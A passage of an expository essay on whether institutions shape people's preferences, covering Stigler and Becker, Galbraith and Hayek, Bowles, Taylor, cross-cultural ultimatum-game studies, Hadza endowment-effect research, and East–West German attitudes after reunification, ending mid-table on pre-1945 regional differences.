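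The objection is overstated for music. A researcher can test whether someone recognises a theme when it returns in another key without asking how often she goes to concerts. If training improves her score and she then listens more, the capital helps explain the increase. Survey evidence is consistent with this account, but also with others. *Demand* (2011), a survey of research on why people consume the arts, reports an Italian finding that people who make music listen to all kinds of it, whereas non-musicians mostly keep to popular music. Musicians may have acquired a skill, as Stigler and Becker would say. They may instead have tried many kinds of music and discovered which suited them, or practice may have formed their liking, as Dewey would say. To choose between these accounts, researchers would need to give musical training to some people at random and measure skill and enjoyment separately.

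Other learned wants fit the model less well. A child horrified by a meat her society forbids does not seem to lack a skill in enjoying it. Values fit even less well. *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?* (Dabbs 2021) extends the method to virtue, which it treats as human capital and so as a tool instead of a taste. On that account, an honest woman keeps her promises because honesty helps her get other things she wants. Some people are like that, but most of us would hesitate to call someone honest if she would give up honesty as soon as she found a better tool.

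Even for music, the model does not explain how people start listening. Stigler and Becker wrote that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. In their model a small head start tends to grow, because a person who listens early gets more out of later listening. Much then depends on what a child's parents play at home and what her school teaches, which are matters of custom. Becker later brought these influences into the theory in *Accounting for Tastes* (1996), where he distinguished a personal stock of capital, formed by past experience, from a social stock, formed by the influence of other people.

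The tastes that stay constant in Stigler and Becker's theory are for very general things, such as euphoria and social distinction. Custom and experience account for nearly all more specific desires, such as the desire for a particular drug or for this year's coat. The theory is useful because it stops economists from inventing a new taste whenever a prediction fails. But it does not show that people's specific desires are independent of their institutions, and it describes one way institutions could shape those desires.

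### Wants that production creates

Stigler and Becker named as their opponent John Kenneth Galbraith, an American economist who had argued that advertising creates desires. In *The Affluent Society*, first published in 1958, Galbraith attacked the belief that a rich country urgently needs to produce more. People buy the most important things first, so he expected their later wants to be less pressing. Economists who disagreed replied that people in rich countries still seem to want more goods very much. Galbraith answered that production creates many of these wants. A family may want a new car because its neighbours have one, or because an advertiser persuades it to want one. He called this the *dependence effect*, and argued that satisfying wants cannot justify production if production creates those wants. He compared an economist who defends production this way to a man who collects money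 for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor keeps the beds full by running people over.

Stigler and Becker replied that advertising changes prices, not tastes. An advertisement for a necklace leads a household to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the necklace will bring it more prestige than it had thought. The household wanted prestige all along, but buying necklaces now seems a cheaper way to get it. This describes many advertisements well. But if the belief is wrong, the household has paid for prestige it will not get, and the purchase is poor evidence that the necklace benefited the household.

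In *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), Hayek accepted most of Galbraith's facts but rejected his conclusion. He agreed that people learn nearly all their wants from others, apart from those for food, shelter and sex. But if that made a want unimportant, he wrote, then "the whole cultural achievement of man is not important." Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and Hayek had learned his own taste for Jane Austen from others. Schools deliberately try to give children such tastes, and nobody thinks worse of them for it.

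This refutes Galbraith's statement that wants must be original with the individual to be urgent. But Galbraith also had a narrower complaint about how economists count benefits. Suppose an advertiser makes a man ashamed of his old car and then sells him a new one. The sale relieves a discomfort that the advertiser caused, and the man ends up roughly where he began, with less money. The doctor's patients are in the same position. But a pupil whose teacher gives her a taste for Austen has gained something, even if she now wants to read more novels than she will ever have time for. So to judge whether satisfying a want that other people created is a benefit, we have to ask whether it does more than repair the harm of creating it.

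Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want, because each competes with other producers and with the example of the customer's friends. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could decide what consumers want. The evidence on brands favours Hayek, since studies from the 1950s found that personal contact did more than advertising to make people switch brands of food or soap. But these studies do not show whether all advertisers together make people want more goods than they otherwise would. Galbraith did not show this either. He reported that American advertisers spent about $110 billion in 1987, which shows that they expected a return but not what they achieved. *From Galbraith to Economic Freedom*, a critique from the Institute of Economic Affairs in London, complains that no scientific study has validated his analysis.

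### How institutions could change preferences

Economists call preferences *endogenous* when they change with the institutions under which people live. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), Samuel Bowles, an economist at the University of Massachusetts, reviewed how this might happen, without asking whether wants were real or artificial. He used "preferences" broadly to cover values and habits as well as tastes.

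Bowles insisted on separating a change in preferences from a change in incentives. A worker who obeys a foreman because the foreman can dismiss him may have the same preferences as before. If he also begins to prize obedience in his children, where his job gives him no incentive to, then the job has probably changed what he values. Bowles's best evidence is of this kind. The sociologist Melvin Kohn and his collaborators surveyed employed men in the United States, Japan and Poland, and found that those who directed their own work also valued self-direction more in raising their children and in their leisure. Because independent men may seek out independent jobs, Kohn's group followed people over time in related studies, and found effects in both directions. In Sweden, where employers were redesigning many jobs between 1968 and 1974, Robert Karasek found that workers whose jobs became more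 passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics. However, the redesigned jobs were not assigned at random, so some other change in these workers' lives may explain the result.

Work is one of five channels that Bowles described. Another is how a market leads people to see a choice. In Rwanda, families had a duty to share inherited land, but not land they had bought, with relatives who lacked land. Markets also affect how much people gain from being trustworthy. Thai rice buyers can check quality on the spot and need not know the seller, whereas buyers of raw rubber cannot check it and rely on sellers they trust. Rewards may matter as well, because payment can reduce people's interest in a task for its own sake. *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) later examined this effect across 50 experiments.

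The last channel is the upbringing of children. Two American studies from the early 1970s found that supervisors gave high ratings to workers whose colleagues described them as dependable and punctual, and low ratings to those described as creative or independent. High-school teachers graded pupils in much the same way, even after the researcher controlled for test scores. Bowles admitted that nobody knew whether schools produce the traits they reward.

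Some of these examples may not involve any change in preferences. A Rwandan who refuses to share the field he bought may be as generous as his father but follow a different rule for bought land. Bowles himself said that markets in general may bring out selfish behaviour without making people more selfish. He knew of no evidence that the way a market frames a choice still affects what people choose once that framing is gone. He expected that little of the evidence for the five channels would convince a determined sceptic.

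Unlike Stigler and Becker's account of habit, Bowles's model of how a culture settles down has people copy a trait partly because it benefits them and partly because it is common. Suppose they give both equal weight, and commonness begins to favour a trait once half the population has it. If 80 per cent have the trait, its popularity can offset a disadvantage of 0.3 units (0.8 minus 0.5). The trait will stay at 80 per cent, provided that its disadvantage would grow faster than its popularity if it spread further. So a custom can last even though it benefits people less than the alternative. Copying may still be sensible for each person, because finding out what works best takes time, but the result can be terrible for everyone, as in societies with a custom of blood revenge. A new institution can shift the balance by changing a trait's benefits, who meets whom, or how strongly people conform.

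### Two institutions and two sets of preferences

When institutions shape people's preferences, it is hard to say which institution is better for them. Suppose a country can choose between two economic institutions. Institution M gives each person 4 units of income and 1 unit of time shared with family and neighbours. Institution C gives each person 1 unit of income and 4 units of shared time. People who grow up under M come to care three times as much about income as about shared time, and the reverse is true of people who grow up under C.

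| | Score for institution M | Score for institution C |
|---|---|---|
| People raised under M (3 × income + time) | 3 × 4 + 1 = **13** | 3 × 1 + 4 = **7** |
| People raised under C (income + 3 × time) | 4 + 3 × 1 = **7** | 1 + 3 × 4 = **13** |

Each institution does better when judged by the preferences it forms. If the country has M, everyone will vote to keep it. If a government introduces C anyway, the adults' scores will drop from 13 to 7, but their children will score 13 and vote to keep C. Both votes are sincere, and neither shows that one institution is better than the other.

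Stigler and Becker could try to restore a common standard by saying that everyone has the same basic tastes, and that people raised under M have become skilled at enjoying money while people raised under C have become skilled at enjoying company. The two scores of 13 would then measure the same thing, and the institutions would tie. But nothing that people do could confirm that the scores are comparable. If we doubled all the scores of people raised under C, they would make exactly the same choices, but C would win by 26 to 13. Their behaviour shows how they rank the options, but not how their satisfaction compares with anyone else's.

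The two groups still agree on some comparisons. An institution that gave people 1 of each good would score 4 with both groups, so both would reject it. One that gave 4 of each would score 16 with both and beat M and C. One that gave 3 of each would score 12 with both, one point less than each group gives its own favourite and five more than it gives the other group's favourite. Someone who doesn't know whose preferences should count has a good reason to choose it, but that reason comes from caution or fairness, which neither scoring rule includes.

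Bowles concluded that how people acquire their preferences is a matter of public concern, since one person's honesty or aggression affects others in ways that no contract covers. He acknowledged that a welfare economics built on this idea would have to confront the liberal reluctance to rank people's ends for them. Hayek gave a practical reason for that reluctance in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, where he argued that knowledge of particular circumstances is scattered among millions of people, so no central board can make good use of it. He had in mind cases like a shortage of tin, which users can respond to by watching its price. His argument is a reason not to let an official set everyone's working hours, but it does not show that M is better than C, because what people in M know how to do so well is get what M has taught them to want.

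### Taylor's case that some goods are social

People in each of these countries can at least understand the other's goods. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor gave the constitutive claim its most developed form, arguing that some goods exist only within a particular culture.

In his 1979 essay *Atomism*, Taylor addressed philosophers such as Robert Nozick, who start from individual rights and recognise duties to society only where people have consented to them. Taylor argued that people are usually thought to have such rights because their capacity to choose their own way of life deserves respect. But anyone who values a capacity should also want people to develop it, and a child can develop this one only in a society with the right institutions. She needs a language in which to describe different ways of living, and laws and public debate that keep them open to her. Taylor concluded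 that anyone who asserts these rights also has an obligation to sustain such a society, whether or not they agreed to it.

Taylor's argument is good but limited. It concerns what a person must care about if she thinks everyone has the right to choose. It doesn't assume that people automatically owe support to a society that has benefited them, which a critic could dispute. But it supports only the institutions that develop the capacity to choose, so it can't be used to defend a custom that discourages girls from going to university.

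In *Irreducibly Social Goods* (1990), Taylor considered the view of economists who treat the good of a society as the sum of benefits to individuals. He accepted this view for a dam. Everyone in the valley shares the dam, but its benefit is that each household stays dry, which could in principle have been achieved some other way. He argued that a culture is different because it is part of what makes an act or feeling the kind of thing it is. A man cannot be chivalrous in a society that has no idea of chivalry, however brave and polite he is. Taylor added that some goods consist partly in a shared understanding. Two friends value their friendship as something they have together, and it would not be the same good if each valued the other's company without knowing that the feeling was mutual.

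Methodological individualists can accept much of this, since their rule leaves room for social influences on what people want. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster showed how in *Making Sense of Marx* (1985), where he kept the rule but allowed that people's beliefs and wants can be about groups. If capitalists fear the working class, that fear can't be restated as a list of their feelings about particular workers. But it is still in the minds of individual capitalists, and it explains what they do.

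Elster's distinction also fits the student who wants a degree in chemistry. Nobody can describe her desire without mentioning universities, so Taylor is right about its content. A social scientist can still explain why universities exist, and why she applies to one, by the actions of founders, teachers and employers. Taylor would answer that these people must share an understanding of what a degree is, and that separate beliefs don't add up to a shared understanding. He gave the example of two neighbours who each know that the weather is fine. Once one of them remarks on it to the other, they are attending to it together. An individualist can say that each now knows that the other knows, and knows that the other knows this as well. That description may miss something about talking to a neighbour, but it seems enough to explain what the neighbours do next, which is all that the methodological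 rule requires.

Taylor has the stronger argument about value. When a language dies out, its last speakers can learn another and buy bread as easily as before. But no amount of money could bring back the old jokes, because they needed other people who understood them. An economist who asked each speaker separately what the language was worth would be asking about something none of them can have alone. Still, it is individuals who suffer the loss. Taylor showed that some goods are social by nature, but they could still be good only because of what they do for people's lives.

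### People whom society has not finished

The sociologist Dennis Wrong warned his colleagues in *The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology* (1961) against the idea that society makes people completely, which arguments like Taylor's can suggest. He noticed that they used "socialization" to mean both becoming human through contact with other people and absorbing the norms of one particular society. Everyone who grows up among people is socialized in the first sense, but it doesn't follow that anyone has fully absorbed the local norms. Taylor's argument about the capacity to choose concerns the first sense, so it gives no reason to think that people want whatever their society approves of.

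Wrong also accused sociologists of misusing Freud. They had borrowed the idea that people internalise norms, but took it to mean that people come to want what the norms require. Freud thought that the impulses remain and conflict with the norm, so people with a very strict conscience often feel very guilty. A man can keep his marriage vows all his life and want to break them every week. A researcher who saw only his conduct would wrongly conclude that custom had made him want to keep them.

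Bowles cited the sociologist Mark Granovetter for a related contrast, between the undersocialized people of economics and the oversocialized people of sociology. In his 1985 article *Economic Action and Social Structure*, Granovetter argued that both views isolate people. In the undersocialized view, each person pursues his own interest and is little influenced by the people around him. They have just as little influence in the oversocialized view, because each person is carrying out instructions he absorbed in childhood. Granovetter counted an earlier book by Bowles and Herbert Gintis among his examples of the oversocialized view, because they had argued that schools train each social class for its place at work. He found this mechanical, since a person's class would then determine how he behaves.

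Granovetter wanted social scientists to look at people's continuing relations with one another. When a theatre catches fire, each person in the audience may rush for the door because he expects everyone else to. Members of a family whose house is on fire don't usually trample one another on the stairs. The same man, with the same upbringing and wish to live, behaves differently in the two fires because he knows he can count on his family. An observer who ignored these relations might wrongly conclude that being in a theatre had made him more selfish.

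The example of M and C assumes that everyone who grows up under an institution acquires the preferences that go with it, which is the fault that Wrong and Granovetter described. Suppose instead that three in ten people who grow up under M care most about shared time. They score 7 under M and would score 13 under C, and they know this without having lived anywhere else. M would still win a vote, but its supporters could no longer say that it suits everyone who grew up under it. Only measurement can show how closely people's preferences follow their institutions.

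## Comparisons across societies

Anthropologists first studied how people's aims differ by describing one society at a time. Franz Boas, who taught at Columbia University while Dewey was there, argued that peoples differ mainly because they have learned different ways of living, not because of race. He also rejected the idea that all societies pass through the same stages from savagery to civilisation. His student Ruth Benedict applied this view to what people want. In *Patterns of Culture* (1934), she portrayed the Zuñi of New Mexico as prizing moderation and distrusting anyone who tried to stand out. Among the Kwakiutl of the Pacific coast, by her account, chiefs tried to shame their rivals by giving away or destroying large amounts of property. She thought each culture's institutions centre on a few of the many aims people can have, and that most people born into a culture come to want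 what it rewards.

According to Santarelli, Dewey and these anthropologists influenced each other. Benedict borrowed a comparison from Dewey, who had said that custom affects a person far more than the person affects custom. Dewey likened the difference to that between a family's whole language and the few baby words the family adopts.

A description of one society can refute a claim about everybody. For example, a single people who don't want to outrank their neighbours would disprove the claim that all human beings do. But a description can't show why the Kwakiutl chiefs were so competitive, since their people also differed from the Zuñi in climate, food supply and language. Descriptions of a whole people also tend to leave out the members who don't fit, though Benedict acknowledged that every culture has some.

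Ethnographers can also observe what people do more easily than what they want. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, describe two peoples with a history of foraging who both share meat widely. Among the Aché of Paraguay, successful hunters often leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, to avoid seeming boastful. Hadza hunters in northern Tanzania share because they fear gossip and ostracism, and they sometimes wait outside the camp until dark to sneak meat home. Someone who recorded only who ate the meat might conclude that the two peoples were equally generous.

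### The ultimatum game

Experiments let researchers offer the same choice to people in different societies. In the ultimatum game, the experimenter provisionally gives a sum of money to one player, the proposer, who offers part of it to a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If she refuses, neither gets anything. The players don't know who their partners are, and they play only once.

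If the sum is $10 and can be divided only into whole dollars, a responder who cares only about money will accept $1, since the alternative is nothing. A proposer who cares only about money, and knows the responder does too, will therefore offer $1. University students seldom play this way. Their average offer is 40 to 45 per cent, their most common offer is half, and they refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

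Henrich and colleagues presented such results as evidence against a "selfishness axiom" in economics. In a commentary printed with their article, the economist Ken Binmore objected that economics has no such axiom and assumes that people choose consistently, whether they want money, fairness or something else. He added that even selfish players could settle on any division. If a proposer knows that the responder will refuse anything below $4, his best choice is to offer $4, and she then gains nothing by changing her rule. Binmore was right that generous offers don't refute economic theory, and they don't refute the individualist theory of valuation either, since Schumpeter had already accepted that people want things for others. The argument about custom depends on whether offers differ between societies, and why.

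Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo had all played the ultimatum game in much the same way. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried it with the Machiguenga, who hunt and grow crops in small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers offered only 26 per cent of the money on average, and responders refused just one offer. To find out whether the Machiguenga were unusual, a group of anthropologists and economists adapted the game for people who could not read and took it to more places.

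### Fifteen small-scale societies

Twelve field researchers ran the game with 564 pairs of players in fifteen societies of foragers, herders and small farmers, for stakes worth at least a day's local wage. The results from nine of these societies show the range.

| People | Livelihood | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whale hunting and trade | 57% | Not comparable (the researcher substituted invented offers) |
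| Aché, Paraguay | Gardening and foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardening | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardening | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Gardening and foraging | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | Gardening and foraging | 26% | 1 of 21 |
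| Quichua, Ecuador | Gardening and foraging | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Responders differed as much as proposers. Nearly half the offers to Tsimane responders were 30 per cent or less, and the responders accepted all of these. Hadza responders refused 9 of the 21 offers that were 20 per cent or less. The Au and Gnau refused small offers and offers of more than half about equally often.

A high offer in the ultimatum game may show that the proposer wants to be fair, or only that he fears refusal. For societies with enough refusals, Henrich and colleagues calculated which offer would have earned a proposer the most money, and average offers were generally higher. Risk aversion could not plausibly explain the gap. Even among the Shona of Zimbabwe, where the explanation required the least risk aversion, a proposer would have to value a 50% chance of keeping $9 at no more than four cents. Pessimism about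 the chance of refusal could explain the gap, however. In several societies the average offer was just above the largest offer that anyone seemed likely to refuse, as though proposers did not know how likely refusal was and wanted to be safe.

The dictator game removes this difficulty, because the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. In the three societies that played it, the Orma gave 31 per cent on average, the Hadza 20 per cent and the Tsimane 32 per cent. Hardly anyone gave nothing, although that is the most common choice among students. The Tsimane gave nearly as much as they had offered in the ultimatum game, so fear of refusal probably explains little of their offers in that game.

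The team then looked for features of societies that correlated with high offers. They had no common measure, so the field researchers stood in a line and swapped places with their neighbours until they agreed on the order of the societies they had studied. One ranking ordered the societies by how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperation outside the family. The whale hunters of Lamalera, who need large crews, ranked highest, and the Machiguenga were among the lowest. A second index combined involvement in markets with the size of settlements and the complexity of political life. Together, the two measures accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers between societies.

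Differences between societies accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in individual offers, and most of the variation was between people in the same society. The measures of markets and cooperation explain about half of the differences between societies, so they could account for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in individual offers.

Within each society, people who were more involved in markets did not generally offer more. Wage workers made higher offers among the Orma, but wage work made no difference to offers in six other societies. Offers differed among five Tsimane villages, but not according to how far each was from the nearest market town. If buying and selling taught each person to be fair, we would expect those who do more of it to be fairer than their neighbours. Henrich and colleagues suggest that whole communities acquire norms of fairness, which members learn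 whether or not they trade much themselves. That is plausible, but then the evidence for the effect of markets comes from comparing fifteen societies rather than hundreds of individual players. They also acknowledge that they can't tell whether markets make people fairer to strangers or people who are already fair to strangers find it easier to trade.

### Markets and world religions

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) reported a second round of experiments, with better measures and a partly new team. The 2,148 participants came from fifteen populations, including five from the first round. The researchers measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that was bought rather than grown, hunted or fished, averaged across each community. It ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100 percent in Accra, Ghana, and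 in rural Missouri.

Participants played the ultimatum game, the dictator game and a game in which a third player could punish the first. Suppose the first player has $100 to divide and gives the second only $10. The third player has $50 and can spend $10 of it to take $30 from the first. She gains nothing from this, so her willingness to pay measures how much she wants to punish unfairness.

In each game, people in communities that bought a larger share of their food made larger offers. Offers were about 2 to 3.4 points higher for every extra 20 percentage points of food bought, after the researchers controlled for age, sex, schooling, income, wealth, and the size of households and communities. The average share of food bought in each population accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in average dictator offers between populations. As in the first round, most of the variation was between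 individuals. A model that included food bought, religion and all the other measures accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in individual dictator offers.

Muslims and Christians offered about 6 percentage points more than other people in the dictator game and 10 more in the ultimatum game, though the first figure is imprecise and there was no difference in the third game. This evidence is weak because the comparison depends heavily on a few places. Everybody sampled in eight of the fifteen populations belonged to a world religion, and the Hadza were the only population in which nobody did. Henrich treated the result as tentative.

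He also expected larger communities to punish more, because gossip can enforce norms in a village but not in a town. The results fit this expectation. In a community of 50 people, the model predicted that most players would accept any offer. In one of 5,000, the most common response was to punish any offer below half.

In the second round, ultimatum results in four of the five populations resembled the earlier ones, so the differences between those peoples were not just accidents of one occasion. The Au again made fairly high offers, although they bought only 1 per cent of their food. The team also tested a second people from Papua New Guinea, the Sursurunga, and found the same pattern. People can evidently learn to offer strangers a large share with little exposure to markets.

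Average offers usually fell when the researchers added a third player who could punish, even though the threat of punishment should, if anything, have raised them. Henrich left open why this happened. Perhaps proposers who knew someone could punish them thought less about what was decent and more about what they could get away with.

### Shared ancestors and neighbours

Societies inherit customs from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbours, so they are not separate tests of the theory, which makes these statistics harder to interpret. Suppose five modern peoples inherited both markets and a custom of equal division from the same ancestors. They would look like five confirmations that markets make people fair, but they should count as one. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889.

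Treating populations as independent when they are not can greatly overstate the evidence for a correlation. In the second round, the correlation between bought food and average dictator offers was 0.72. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong in about one in 400 studies of fifteen independent populations, but in about one in six if the fifteen provided only as much information as five independent ones. Nobody knows how many independent populations the fifteen are equivalent to, but the number is probably smaller than fifteen.

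Henrich addressed this by adding controls for continent, so that a general difference between, for example, Africa and South America could not produce the result. The link between markets and offers remained, but the effect of religion disappeared. The check is useful but crude, since it treats the Hadza and wage workers in Accra as equally related to every other African population.

Neighbouring peoples in the first round provide further evidence. In Ecuador, the Achuar and Quichua live in the same community and often intermarry, yet Achuar proposers offered 43 per cent on average and Quichua proposers 25 per cent. The researcher paired players at random across the two groups, so proposers from both faced the same risk of refusal. In western Mongolia, Kazakhs and Torguud Mongols played alike despite deep differences in culture and history. Neighbours can therefore keep different customs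 or behave alike despite different descent, but each of these four groups had only 10 to 15 proposers, too few to show which pattern is more common.

### How players understood the game

People in different societies may see different choices in the same experiment, even when they get the same instructions. In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, and the experimenter increases the total and shares it equally among all the players. When the Orma heard the rules, they at once recognised the game as a *harambee*, the collection that their villages hold to build a school or a road. They put in 58 per cent of their money on average. In Papua New Guinea, accepting a large gift creates a heavy obligation to the giver, who may demand repayment at an awkward time. That would explain why the Au and Gnau refused offers of more than half in the ultimatum game,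 where one player offers another a share of a sum of money and neither gets anything if the offer is refused.

Some researchers encouraged such readings. To make sure the Aché understood the ultimatum game, one researcher compared it to the way they share the fat of a hunted animal, so it is not very surprising that they divided the money much as they divide meat. Such comparisons can't explain all the differences between peoples, because individual researchers often gave the same instructions in different societies and found different results. Using the same procedure, Henrich found average offers of 26 per cent among the Machiguenga, 34 per cent among the Mapuche of Chile and 48 per cent among students in Los Angeles.

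The Orma results also suggest that players recognised a situation and followed the local rule for it, rather than expressing a general disposition. At a real harambee, the Orma expect richer households to give more. Richer players did give more in the public goods game, but not in the ultimatum game, which nobody compared to a harambee. If wealth had made people more generous in general, richer players should have given more in both games.

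Binmore thought that people nearly everywhere start with whichever norm the experiment brings to mind, then adapt to the game as they gain experience of it. He pointed out that after students had played a public goods game repeatedly, with new partners each time, about 90 per cent contributed nothing. But the students had also learned what other people do. Many people are willing to contribute as long as others do, and they will stop when they find that others don't, even if they care about fairness as much as before.

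All of this affects what we can infer about desires from the games. A person who knows one rule for harambees and another for bargaining may want much the same things as people elsewhere. Custom would then explain her behavior without having changed her desires, as may be true of the Rwandans who shared inherited land but not land they had bought. The same doubt applies to the results on markets. Henrich chose anonymous games with cash to measure the norms people apply to strangers in trade. People who buy most of their food have learned such norms, while those who hunt for it may never have needed any. The results therefore support the claim that people in market societies have learned to treat strangers fairly in cash dealings, but they do not show that these people are more generous in the rest of their lives.

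How people play may depend on the group they live in now as well as on how they grew up. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40 per cent on average, compared with 27 per cent in the smaller camps, although people often move between camps. Among the Sangu of Tanzania, farmers refused 5 of 20 offers and herders 1 of 20, although many Sangu switch between farming and herding during their lives. If these small samples are representative, adults can adjust to new customs.

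### Two groups of Hadza

*Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) avoided many of these problems by comparing groups within one people. The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more once you own it. In a classic experiment, researchers gave some people a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. About 90 per cent of each group kept what they had, although people given a free choice split about evenly between the two.

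The Hadza have few possessions, and someone with two knives can expect a person with none to ask for one. But some Hadza have had much more contact with markets than others. Safari companies bring tourists to camps near the village of Mangola because the village is only a few hours from a main road. In 1995, about one carload came each week in the high season, and by 2010, 10 to 20 came each week. The Hadza there sell bows and arrows to tourists and buy food and alcohol in the village. Tourists rarely visit camps in the more remote parts of the region, since finding those camps can take days.

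The researchers tested 91 Hadza adults. Each participant received one of two packets of biscuits, chosen at random, and could swap it for the other. Participants then made the same choice with two lighters. People with no attachment to what they have been given should swap about half the time, because chance will give them the item they like less about half the time. Hadza in the remote camps swapped 53 per cent of the time, and those near Mangola swapped 25 per cent of the time.

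Comparing the two groups of Hadza gives stronger evidence about the effect of institutions than comparing the Machiguenga with students in Los Angeles, who differ from them in almost everything. The two Hadza groups share their ancestry, their customs and most of their way of life, and the same researcher tested both, so there are fewer other explanations for the gap between their results.

One possible explanation is that people who were already attached to their possessions moved closer to the village. If some people were keepers, who never swap, and everyone else swapped half the time, half the people near Mangola would have to be keepers to bring the rate down to 25 per cent, while the remote camps could have almost none. Nearly every keeper would therefore have had to move to the camps near Mangola. Apicella and colleagues found little sign of movement on that scale. Among people in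 the exposed camps and two remote camps across the lake, only 3.8 per cent of social ties linked the two sides. People who had moved would presumably have left more friends and relatives behind.

The study's main weakness is the small number of camps. All the exposed participants came from just three, and people who live together influence one another, so the 182 choices are far from independent. Galton's problem therefore arises within a single people too. If some other local habit made people in those three camps reluctant to swap, the researchers might have mistaken its effect for that of tourism.

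The two groups may also have understood the offer differently. The biscuits and lighters were among the parting gifts participants received on the researcher's last day in their camp (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues 2013, *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*). Someone used to selling to tourists might suspect that a visitor who offers to exchange a gift is bargaining, and keep what he has. Someone who rarely deals with visitors might see no reason for caution. However, the gap persisted, at 21 percentage points instead of 32, when participants were not holding the gift. In this version, the researcher put both items on the ground, tossed a coin to decide which one was the participant's, and handed nothing over until the participant had chosen.

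Even if contact with outsiders did cause the difference, the study can't show which part of that contact mattered. The Hadza near Mangola had bought and sold things, but they had also worked for pay, seen new goods and watched how tourists behave. Apicella and colleagues warn against concluding that trade itself creates the endowment effect. They also mention an earlier study in which the economist John List found no endowment effect among experienced traders of sports cards. People may become more attached to what they own after a little experience of markets, then less attached as they gain much more.

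## Historical events that changed institutions for some people only

The Hadza who live near tourists may have moved there because they already liked to keep their possessions. To rule out such explanations, a researcher needs an institution that reached people regardless of what they wanted. Treaties, conquests and government orders sometimes impose one. A *natural experiment* is an event outside the researcher's control that exposes some people to a condition but not other, similar people.

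The reasoning is a subtraction:

*observed gap = effect of the institution + gap that would have existed without it*

Suppose 60 per cent of people on one side of a border want the state to provide pensions, against 45 per cent on the other side. If the two populations would have stayed alike under the same institutions, the difference in institutions accounts for all 15 points. If they already differed by 10 points, and would have gone on differing by that much, it accounts for only 5. Nobody can observe how much they would have differed under the same institutions, because each population lived through only one history. Researchers have to estimate it from what the two populations were like beforehand, why the border ran where it did, and who crossed it later.

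### East and West Germans after reunification

Germany looks like an ideal case. The Allies split the country in 1945, and the East spent the next 45 years under one of the most rigid communist regimes. In 1988 an East German with a university degree took home 15 per cent more than a manual worker, compared with 70 per cent more in West Germany. In October 1990 the East abruptly adopted the West's political and economic system. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2006; final version 2007), Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln compared East Germans with West Germans to find out whether communism had changed what people want from the state.

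Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln thought that people who had lived under an intrusive state might have turned against it or come to see it as indispensable. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same households every year. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said who should be responsible for people's financial security when they are unemployed, sick, old, in need of care or raising a family. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln counted anyone who answered "only the state" or "mostly the state" as a supporter of state provision, and anyone who had lived in East Germany before reunification as East German, wherever they lived afterwards.

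In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to support state provision than West Germans of similar age, income, education and occupation. Comparing people with similar incomes matters because East Germans were poorer, and poorer people gain more from redistribution whatever their upbringing. The gap was wider among older people, and older East Germans had spent longer under communism.

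The gap also narrowed between 1997 and 2002. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years if it kept closing at the same speed. They attributed about a third of this convergence to older people dying and younger people coming of age, and two thirds to individuals changing their minds.

When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, the convergence had nearly stalled. East Germans were still 9.8 points more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for the sick, and that gap had shrunk by only 1.5 points in fifteen years. At that rate, it would take 98 years to close. Only the gap on unemployment had narrowed clearly since 2002. Most of the narrowing now came from younger generations replacing older ones, and individuals' views had, on average, stopped converging.

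Germans born after reunification differ in the same way. Wherever they live now, those whose parents had lived in the East are more likely to support state provision than those whose parents had lived in the West, and their answers resemble their own parents'. So an institution may keep influencing people through their families after it is gone. But parents pass on genes and economic circumstances as well as opinions, so the resemblance doesn't show how much of it comes from teaching.

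It is harder to say whether East Germans had different desires. Nearly everyone wants a secure old age, and the survey question was only about who should provide it. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln also found that East Germans were more likely to believe that social conditions determine how people's lives go. Someone who believes that bad luck causes most unemployment will want more generous support than someone who blames laziness, even if they care equally about the unemployed. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln concluded that this belief was one reason for the gap and that East Germans' familiarity with state provision was another. The second reason is closer to Dewey's idea of habit.

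### Differences older than the border

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln assumed that the two parts of Germany were indistinguishable until 1945. They pointed out that average incomes were almost identical in the 1920s and 1930s, and that in 1898 the Social Democrats led in about as many constituencies in the East as in the West. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) tested this assumption in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, using records from more than 800 counties.

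The Allies agreed on the border between East and West Germany in London in September 1944. Western troops later advanced far into the future East Germany and then withdrew, so the border did not mark where the armies had stopped. It followed the old boundaries of German states and Prussian provinces almost exactly, and therefore separated regions with their own histories.

| Average across counties | Future West Germany | Future East Germany |
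|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of the labour force, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Vote for the Communist Party, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% |
| Protestants, 1925 | 49% | 91% |
| Women's labour-force participation, 1925 | 32.5% | 38.5% |
| Births outside marriage, 1937 | 6.7% | 10.0% |

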